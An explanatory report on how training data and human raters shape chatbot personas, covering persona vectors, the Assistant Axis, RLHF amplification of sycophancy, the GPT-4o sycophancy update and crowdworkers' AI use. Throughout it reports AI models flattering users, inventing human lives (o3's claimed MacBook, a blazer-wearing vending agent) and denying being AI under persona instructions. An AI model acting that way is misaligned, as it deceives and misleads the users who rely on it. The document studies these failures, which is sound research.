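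1. A model turns the description into two sets of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, and writes questions that might bring the trait out.
2. The chatbot answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the researchers record its activations.
3. They average the activations for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, v.
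4. For each example in the new training data, they record the activations for the reply in the data, a, and for the reply the chatbot would have written itself, b.
5. They measure how far the difference between the two points in the direction of v:

> score = (a − b) · v / |v|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. The average score over the dataset shows how strongly the dataset would push the chatbot towards the trait.

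Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activations are (5, 6) for sycophantic answers and (2, 2) for the others. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), and its length is 5. A user writes "I failed my exam", and the chatbot's own reply has the activations (2, 1). One worker's reply, "You're brilliant, the examiner got it wrong", has the activations (4, 5). The difference from the chatbot's reply is (2, 4), so the worker's reply scores (2 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5, or 4.4. Another worker's reply, "I'm sorry. When's the resit?", has the activations (3, 0) and scores −0.2. Training on the first reply would make the chatbot more sycophantic, while training on the second would hardly change its sycophancy.

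The comparison with the chatbot's own reply matters because a flattering example won't change a model that is already equally flattering. A dataset's score therefore depends on the model being trained, and the same workers' conversations could make one model warmer and another colder.

Such measurements can reveal a problem earlier than questioning the finished model would. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests. A developer can also weaken a trait without retraining by subtracting its persona vector while the chatbot is running.

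The method can also miss traits. Somebody has to think of a trait before software can look for it, and nobody who ordered insecure code would have thought to test for a wish to enslave humanity. The standard procedure also fails to find a direction for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered one such direction by borrowing it from a related model with different training, so a failed search does not prove that a trait is absent. The vectors may also be less reliable for the slang and sarcasm of real workers, because they come from a model's own writing.

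### How far a model is from its default persona

Persona vectors measure one trait at a time, while the Assistant Axis measures how close a model is to its default persona overall. To find the axis, Lu and colleagues had models play many roles. For each role, they averaged a model's activations over up to 1,200 replies in which it played the role convincingly. They then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction, and a model's position along it at any moment is a single number.

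The researchers also steered two base models along this axis. When they pushed the models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed the sentence "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant might, and less often mentioned a religious purpose. The assistant character thus seems to have developed from helpful human characters already in the base model, with its identity as an AI added only later.

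Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Emotional and philosophical conversations caused drift, but chatbots stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a chatbot's position, so a practical request can bring a drifting model back. The message predicted only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next.

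A persona can be far from the default assistant without being harmful. Angels and demons are about equally far from it, but a model playing a demon is more willing to help with a crime. Still, models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept the activations from moving too far from that end, harmful replies to prompts designed to corrupt the persona fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of knowledge, maths and similar skills did not drop. This limit might suit a general assistant but could be a nuisance for a character model, because playing Bea Holloway, the blunt coach, requires some distance from the default.

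Lu and colleagues studied finished models and used other models to write the prompts, so their experiments needed no worker-written training data. The axis could measure how a batch of workers' conversations changes a chatbot's default persona, but they did not try this.

Models steered away from the assistant end also began to claim human backgrounds. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo, and in the role of a software debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

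### Claims to a human life

Chatbots can learn to make false claims about themselves from honest workers, such as the actor in Cho and colleagues' project who went for a real walk to avoid deceiving a user. Similarly, if a developer pays people to chat as themselves, one of them might truthfully answer "Any plans tonight?" with "Taking my daughter to her swimming lesson", which would be false if a chatbot said it.

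Both theories can explain the mistake. The model may have picked up a habit of mentioning daughters, or it may have inferred that the speaker is a parent. In the second case, it could also invent a school run and a mortgage that no worker had mentioned. Deleting every sentence about children might not prevent the mistake, because other remarks would still suggest a human speaker.

In an early study, *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how often training text contains replies that a machine could not truthfully give. Mechanical Turk workers judged about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, imagining the speaker as either a humanoid robot or a chatbot from 2027. Which one they imagined made little difference. Because many submissions were careless, only 47% passed the researchers' checks, but this left ratings of 880 exchanges.

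| Source of the replies | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Single lines from Persona-Chat's personas | about half |
| Multi-Session Chat, in which paid workers with personas get to know each other | about 30% |
| Reddit | about 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, conversations based on an encyclopedia article | about 14% |
| Conversations in which workers comfort a partner or ask for a donation | about 10% |
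| MultiWOZ, conversations about bookings and similar tasks | almost none |
| Blender, a chatbot | about a third |

Following the researchers' instructions, the workers invented human characters for Persona-Chat. If half of all the lines in these personas are impossible for a machine, and such lines occur independently, only about 3% of five-line personas could be true of a machine.

Blender had learned from Reddit and from conversations similar to several of the other sources in the table. It made impossible claims at least as often as most of this text did, so the training clearly did not teach it to leave out claims only a human could make. With about 100 replies per source, the difference between 30% and a third is too small to be meaningful. The study also had no second Blender trained without the human claims, so it doesn't prove that the workers' text caused Blender's claims, though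 that is the obvious explanation.

The low figure for comforting conversations suggests that workers can write sympathetic replies without often mentioning their own lives, if the task is to listen. A developer who wants a warm model could ask workers for this kind of conversation and save personal small talk for character models, whose descriptions call for a past.

Worker-written text isn't the only source of such claims. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model in charge of vending machines told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Workers are unlikely to have written an example of that last claim. Marks and colleagues think that these models draw on the human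 characters in their pre-training data. If so, models make human-like claims by default, and post-training has to correct this.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading models from 2024 for human-like behaviour. A model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each. In one example, the user asked how the chatbot dealt with uncomfortable situations, and it replied that it had found it helpful to take deep breaths. Claims like this were less common than general sympathy and the use of "I". For most of the 14 behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the first reply, so workers who rate only opening replies will miss many of them.

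### When users ask directly

A chatbot that mentions an invented daughter in passing is doing something different from one that denies being a machine when asked. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 3,152 questions from about 750 people in 49 countries trying to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked, for instance, whether the speaker was married, or suggested a video call.

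The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models that were playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. The instructions for these roles didn't say whether to admit to being an AI. The rate at which models admitted it ranged from 8% to 92%. GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and the later GPT-5.1 86%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 66%. The failures included evasive answers as well as lies.

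Such large differences within one company suggest that training decisions matter. But the wording of the question explained more of the variation in the text models' results (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). A developer who trains a chatbot to answer honestly when asked "Are you an AI?" can't assume that it will answer every other phrasing honestly. The human questions were also far more varied than those that models wrote for comparison, so text from people is clearly more useful than synthetic data here.

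Prompts can easily override any honesty that models learn in training. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models asked about their expertise mentioned being an AI more than 99% of the time when they had no professional role. When they were given a role, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, they mentioned it in 36.2% of replies. In *RealityTest*, a single instruction not to disclose being an AI lowered even the best models' disclosure rates to below 30%. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models did not admit to being AIs in any of the 300 answers.

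These studies describe models' behaviour but do not trace it to particular training text. A model that claims to be human when a scammer tells it to is following instructions, whereas one that mentions its daughter unprompted has probably learned this from its data. Removing workers' life stories from the data would help only with unprompted claims like this.

A character model needs a finer distinction because its users want it to have a past. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) makes much the same distinction as Anthropic's constitution. The model need not disclose that it is an AI when a question merely implies human experience, but it must when a user sincerely asks what they are talking to, even during role-play. Bea could keep her past as a coach, but if the user writes, "Out of character, you're a bot, right?", she would have to say yes. Workers who write her lines can demonstrate both kinds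 of answer, and the model needs examples of each to learn when to drop the role.

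## Traits that human raters reward

Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can produce a flattering chatbot. If they choose the flattering reply slightly more often than the honest one, the reward model learns to score flattering replies slightly higher, and RL can turn that difference into a habit.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a student whose essay still needs work asks a chatbot, "Is my essay ready to hand in?" One reply is "It's excellent, send it!" and another is "Nearly. Your second paragraph needs evidence." If raters choose the first reply 55% of the time, the scores that best fit their choices under the Bradley-Terry formula differ by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of the flattering reply.

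If training only maximised the score, the chatbot would give the flattering reply every time, because that reply scores 0.2 points higher. The 45% of choices that favoured the other reply would have no visible effect on its behaviour.

In practice, developers penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its reference model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result to calculate how far this restrains the chatbot. With only two possible replies, it comes down to

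> new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

The odds are the chance of the flattering reply divided by the chance of the honest one. β measures how strongly training favors higher scores, and a weaker penalty makes it larger. With a gap of 0.2, each extra unit of β multiplies the odds by about 1.22. The table shows the result for a chatbot that flattered half the time before this training and for one that flattered 1% of the time.

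| β | Flattery after training, from 50% | Flattery after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 81% |

At a β of 1, the first chatbot flatters exactly as often as raters prefer. Stronger training makes it flatter far more often than they prefer, although the ratings have not changed. The second chatbot takes much more training to become flattering because it rarely produces a flattering reply for training to reinforce.

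Picking the highest-scoring of several replies has a similar effect. If half of a chatbot's candidate replies are flattering, and each of them scores slightly higher than any honest one, the highest-scoring of four replies will be flattering 94% of the time.

Training can favour corrections even when raters prefer flattery in most comparisons. Suppose an agreeable reply beats each of nine weak corrections 55% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 90% of the time. The agreeable reply wins slightly more than half of the comparisons. But the excellent correction scores so far above it that corrections have the higher average score, and gentle training will favour them. Workers who write a few very good corrections may therefore achieve more than workers who write many mediocre ones.

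Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several candidate replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher on average and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

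### Evidence from preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence that preference data favour agreement with the user. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices when the others stayed the same.

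Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthful replies also had an advantage. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is realistic.

The researchers also compared persuasive replies that agreed with a user's misconception with replies that corrected it, using 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored the persuasive reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This was a hard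 test, because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

Later studies measured different kinds of agreement separately. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. These raters seem to have rewarded the kind of reply that comforts a student who has failed an exam, but not the kind that agrees the examiner was unfair.

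In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the claims in users' messages, judge whether they were valid, and grade how far each reply agreed. In three datasets, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, but ties were the most common result.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
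|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' data | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the raters' preference for agreement was in response to true claims, where agreeing is correct. For invalid moral claims, the more agreeable reply won more often than the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

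Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preferences only weakly favour validation, and that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The figures support the first point, but a weak preference could still be harmful after RL. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, which is more than in the essay example. A reward model could also learn to favour agreement from thousands of examples with valid claims, then favour it when claims are invalid. The researchers acknowledge this risk but cannot say how large it is, because they did not train a model on the datasets.

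### Sycophancy before any ratings

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small, openly documented models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) for sycophancy at each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or took the user's side in personal matters.

In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came during OLMo 3's RL on tasks with checkable answers, where nobody rates the tone of a reply.

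The SFT stage also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. Judging by the models' internal activity, the datasets most associated with sycophancy were all SFT datasets, and those about personas tended to score especially high. Developers worried about flattery therefore need to check the example conversations as well as the ratings.

However, a sizable part of this SFT data came from more advanced models that had already had preference training, so the tastes of earlier raters may have reached the new models through that data. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. Models of three to eight billion parameters may also differ from the largest ones.

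These results are consistent with the theory of amplification, which predicts that preference training will reduce sycophancy wherever corrections earn higher scores. Sharma and colleagues had already obtained mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, while using it for RL made the model more likely to repeat them. In their experiments, too, some sycophancy was present before RL began.

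### Warmth and accuracy

Raters and developers may want a chatbot to be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether making a chatbot warmer also makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 real chatbot conversations, containing 3,667 pairs of messages, and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

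*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports higher error rates on all four tests:

| Test | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| MedQA, medical questions | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA, common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo, requests that invite conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 4.9 |

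The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training added an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average.

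The warm models did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. Developers who run only such tests would miss the problem. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates rose by at most three points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth, rather than the training itself, probably caused the errors.

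Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that isolating the effect of warmth requires a comparison with models trained on the same data without any change of tone. When they trained three models on about 16,000 conversations of the same kind with the original replies unchanged, accuracy still fell. A Llama model's score on TruthfulQA, for example, dropped from 0.74 to 0.65 whether the replies were original or warm. The researchers attribute the decline to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

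They then wrote new training data that resembled the tests, in one version that was warm throughout and another whose tone suited the subject. General accuracy held up much better. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the Llama model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with uniform warmth and only to 0.42 with the adapted tone. The other two models also scored lower with uniform warmth. The mismatch between training data and tests seems to explain part of the loss of accuracy, and constant warmth another part. A developer might therefore avoid much of the damage by asking workers for sympathy where it fits.

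### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of a company rewarding the wrong trait. In the first of its two accounts of the update, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's explanation that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

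According to the second, more detailed account, from 2 May, OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

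Users influenced the outcome during training, when their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provided part of the reward, and again when a small group tried the finished model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI doesn't blame hired raters. It says that people or existing models wrote the ideal replies for supervised fine-tuning, but doesn't say where the main reward signal came from. If that signal relied on workers' comparisons, the workers may have restrained the flattery that users' ratings encouraged.

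Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, because people like to have their own beliefs confirmed. A contractor who reads a stranger's conversation may not share the stranger's belief. The researchers have not tested this. Their idea could explain the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages, but that dataset also differs from the others in many ways.

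The third group, OpenAI's expert testers, came closest to catching the problem. These experienced employees chatted with the model before its release, and some told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they spoke of tone and style and did not call it sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its other tests looked good. It released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* describes the company as ignoring its testers, but by OpenAI's account it considered their impressions and gave the numbers more weight.

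OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. Its contractors on Project Lily now mark down sycophantic replies. The company published no measurements that would let outsiders check which of the changes to GPT-4o did the most harm.

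### Time spent as a reward

A developer can also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, without asking anyone for an opinion. Chai, a company whose users talk to many different characters, published an early experiment of this kind in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a reward model on labels that software derived from users' behaviour. The chatbot, built on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, generated several replies, and the reward model rejected those with low scores.

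Chai compared versions of the system on groups of 10,000 new users. The best one made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who kept coming back by more than 30%. The company did this by filtering the model's replies, without changing the model. Meta later used a far more elaborate process for its characters, and several of its updates also increased the time users spent with them.

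The argument for treating these numbers as a sign of value is that people who find the characters dull can stop using a companion app. A user's daily return reflects a more sincere opinion than a rating from a worker who is paid to imagine one. Longer conversations can also come from better memory, funnier replies or characters that follow their descriptions.

Experiments on flattery show that people's wish to use a chatbot again is not enough to judge it by. In two of the studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed conflicts with other people with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its replies higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, but they were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The sycophantic replies also mentioned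 the other person and that person's point of view less often.

A company that measured only ratings and intention to return would have judged the sycophantic chatbot better on both. However, participants only stated their intentions, so these results do not show that anyone became dependent or that a friendship ended. Such flattery is common in ordinary chatbots. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

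To distinguish value from dependence, a company would have to follow people for longer and ask about things outside the app, such as sleep, friendships and whether they had tried to cut down.

### Whose preferences count

Raters also bring their own views to the task. If they share a user's misconception, they will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it, whether or not they like flattery. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tried to show how raters' views differ. It recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants first answered questions about their background and the behaviour they wanted from a chatbot.

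The researchers did not tell participants what a good reply was. They also linked each rating to an anonymised profile of the person who gave it, a link most preference datasets lack. A developer can use these profiles to see whether people of different countries, ages or political views choose different replies. The conversations focus on controversial and value-laden subjects, where the researchers expected people to disagree most.

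The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters can matter a great deal, but it does not isolate the effect of country, age or politics, because the two projects also used different conversations and asked for judgements in different ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute their results to who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are asked to do.

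A standard reward model combines all raters' choices into one score, which can erase a minority's preferences. For example, 100 raters might compare a joking reply with a serious one. Eighty of them mildly like jokes and choose the joking reply 65% of the time. The other 20 find such jokes disrespectful and choose it 10% of the time. Overall, the raters choose the joking reply 54% of the time. If the chatbot originally joked half the time, training with a β of 20 would make it joke in about 96% of its replies, including those to people who strongly dislike the jokes.

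Recruiting a representative sample doesn't solve this, because the average still favors the majority even when the minority makes up the right share of the raters. The company would have to keep the groups' ratings separate or let the chatbot adapt to each user.

Adapting to users can make a chatbot more considerate, for example by leaving out jokes for someone who dislikes them, but knowing a user's beliefs also makes it easier to say what that user wants to hear. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

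### Whether guidelines and training help

Companies can reply that these biases come from careless instructions and untrained raters. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had to judge difficult misconceptions without looking anything up, and raters who knew something about the subject and could use a search engine would probably do better. Raters also don't inevitably reward agreement, since those in Community Alignment showed a low preference for it.

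Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing written instructions, although a language model did the judging. They had Claude write instructions for judging replies by values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony included "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

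The researchers then used RL to train copies of a small Llama model, each with a judge that followed different instructions. They had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, one judge emphasised it and another favoured its opposite. In all 20 cases, the copy trained with the first judge agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained with the second. The rates averaged 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under neutral instructions.

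This partly supports the companies' argument, because wording alone consistently affected the trained model. But even instructions that opposed the risky values lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with neutral ones. The gap was still growing when training ended, so longer training might have widened it further. Human raters may also respond differently from a language model, particularly if a supervisor corrects them.

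Guidelines for ratings also come too late to prevent the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found after SFT. The people or models that write the demonstrations need similar instructions, with examples of warm replies that still correct the user. As a further safeguard, Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting points whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. This requires software that can recognise agreement, even when a chatbot implies it by leaving something out, and a chatbot in training may learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

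A direct test would randomly assign raters to ordinary or detailed guidelines, train identical models on the two sets of ratings, and compare how often each model flatters users and how often it contradicts users who are right. None of these studies did this. Even if detailed guidelines proved better, they would help only if the company acted on what its trained people reported. OpenAI did not do so when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

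## Careless, AI-written and hostile submissions

Even with good guidelines, some raters click without reading, some submit a chatbot's answer, and a few deliberately choose the worse reply. Random clicks mostly dilute what a model learns from honest raters, while AI-written submissions shift its persona in a consistent direction.

### Random and reversed ratings

Suppose Bea Holloway, the blunt coach, has two possible replies to "I skipped my run again", and 80% of honest raters prefer reply A, the blunt one. If 20% of all raters choose at random, half of those will pick A anyway, so A's share falls to 74%:

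> 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

A rater who always reverses an honest choice does twice as much damage as one who tosses a coin, so 10% of them have the same effect:

> 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A is still ahead, so training will make Bea blunter, but less strongly. Random raters can't turn a majority into a minority, however many there are, and reversers can do so only if they outnumber the honest raters.

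A company can partly compensate for careless raters by buying more ratings. If 20% of raters choose at random, it needs about 56% more ratings to measure a close preference equally well. But extra ratings don't correct how heavily large faults count relative to small ones. The table shows the gap in scores that best fits the ratings under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Honest raters who prefer the better reply | Share after adding 20% random raters | Gap from honest ratings | Gap from mixed ratings |
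|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The gap shrinks by a fifth for a matter of taste, but by more than half for a reply that almost everyone rejects, such as one in which Bea mocks a bereaved user. The reward model will then treat serious faults as less serious than raters do.

Careless ratings aren't always random. A rater who always picks the longer reply trains the chatbot to ramble, while one who always clicks on the left adds only random noise, provided that software shuffles the replies.

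Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst reply on purpose, or chose at random without concentrating. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. If 80% of honest raters prefer reply A to reply B, one person among 300 who always chooses the reply they think is worse lowers A's share only to 79.8% on average. A group of dishonest raters with a shared purpose would be a greater danger, because their ratings would all shift the result in the same direction.

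### Why AI-written submissions don't average out

Now suppose that the 20% copy their choices from a chatbot that picks the gentler reply 95% of the time. A's share falls to 65%, compared with 74% if they chose at random. If only 55% of honest raters prefer A, the copied ratings lower its share to 45%, and training will make Bea gentler even though most people who read the replies prefer A. Buying more ratings from the same mixture of workers won't correct the error.

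If a hundred workers secretly use the same chatbot to write demonstrations, their demonstrations will all share its habits. A developer that openly uses synthetic data at least knows which model wrote it and can filter out phrases that model overuses.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, give an example of how similar AI-written text can be. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 250 people about drones and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. One question asked whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using AI in the main part of the study, 16 chose a scientist or technologist. Six named Alan Turing and five named Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist, and their most common answer was somebody they knew, such as a late relative. Workers playing a Viking, a librarian and a coach might also give similar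 answers if they all took them from a chatbot.

AI-written text can also look better than text workers write themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, had crowdworkers summarise medical abstracts. The summaries that seemed to be AI-written were much more alike than the others (45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity), but they kept more of the important terms (40.1% against 31.2%). A reviewer who checks the quality of summaries one by one would tend to prefer the AI-written ones, because the similarity only becomes obvious when many are compared.

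### How many workers use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the best-known early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of medical abstracts from summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Using it on 46 new summaries from Mechanical Turk, they estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. This figure doesn't carry over to other tasks, because summarising a medical paper is hard for a person and very easy for a chatbot.

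In a much larger study from October 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used the chatbot at least weekly and also worked on Prolific, which recruits research participants. They matched these histories with the workers' 712,930 submissions and looked for chats that had helped with a task.

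| Study | Workers and task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | about a third of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | Mechanical Turk, survey on drones | 83.7% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | Prolific, the same survey | 8% of participants |
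| Sehgal and colleagues, December 2022 to February 2026 | Prolific, more than 127,000 studies of all kinds | 1% of submissions |

The platform seems to matter a lot, but about 41% of Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same people or groups working together. Sehgal and colleagues' figure is the only one based on direct observation, but it covers only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of these workers also used another AI service more than once a month.

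Although the average was low, a few workers used ChatGPT heavily. About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. A developer with thousands of raters might hardly notice a few such people, but in a project like Cho and colleagues', with one actor per character, one of them could write an entire character with a chatbot.

In 55% of the affected submissions, ChatGPT supplied something subjective, such as an opinion or preference, which is what developers pay raters for. AI use was more likely in longer and better-paid studies. Contractors who write role-play for data vendors spend much longer on their work than most survey participants do, so they may use AI more often, but none of these studies measured this.

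### The September 2026 dismissals

Cox's article, published by 404 Media on 22 September 2026, is the clearest evidence that the problem has reached data vendors. He obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that many people had been caught. Cox does not say how many were dismissed.

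Some contractors review others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots (too many dashes, for example) and very quick work. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. In internal chat channels, contractors post examples and ask, "Is this AI?", and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

Reviewers must not use detection software, which the instructions call unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly and translation tools. The ban on detectors makes sense even if a detector is fairly accurate. Suppose one catches 90% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, it will flag 90 of those and 198 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged submissions will be honest. If 30% are AI-written, only about 5% of the flagged submissions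 will be honest. A vendor therefore can't trust the result without knowing how common cheating is.

Human reviewers can also be wrong about who used AI, particularly when a worker writes formal English or often uses dashes. The instructions forbid reviewers to tell workers why they suspect AI, because that would make its use easier to hide. The rule also makes it hard for an innocent worker to answer the accusation.

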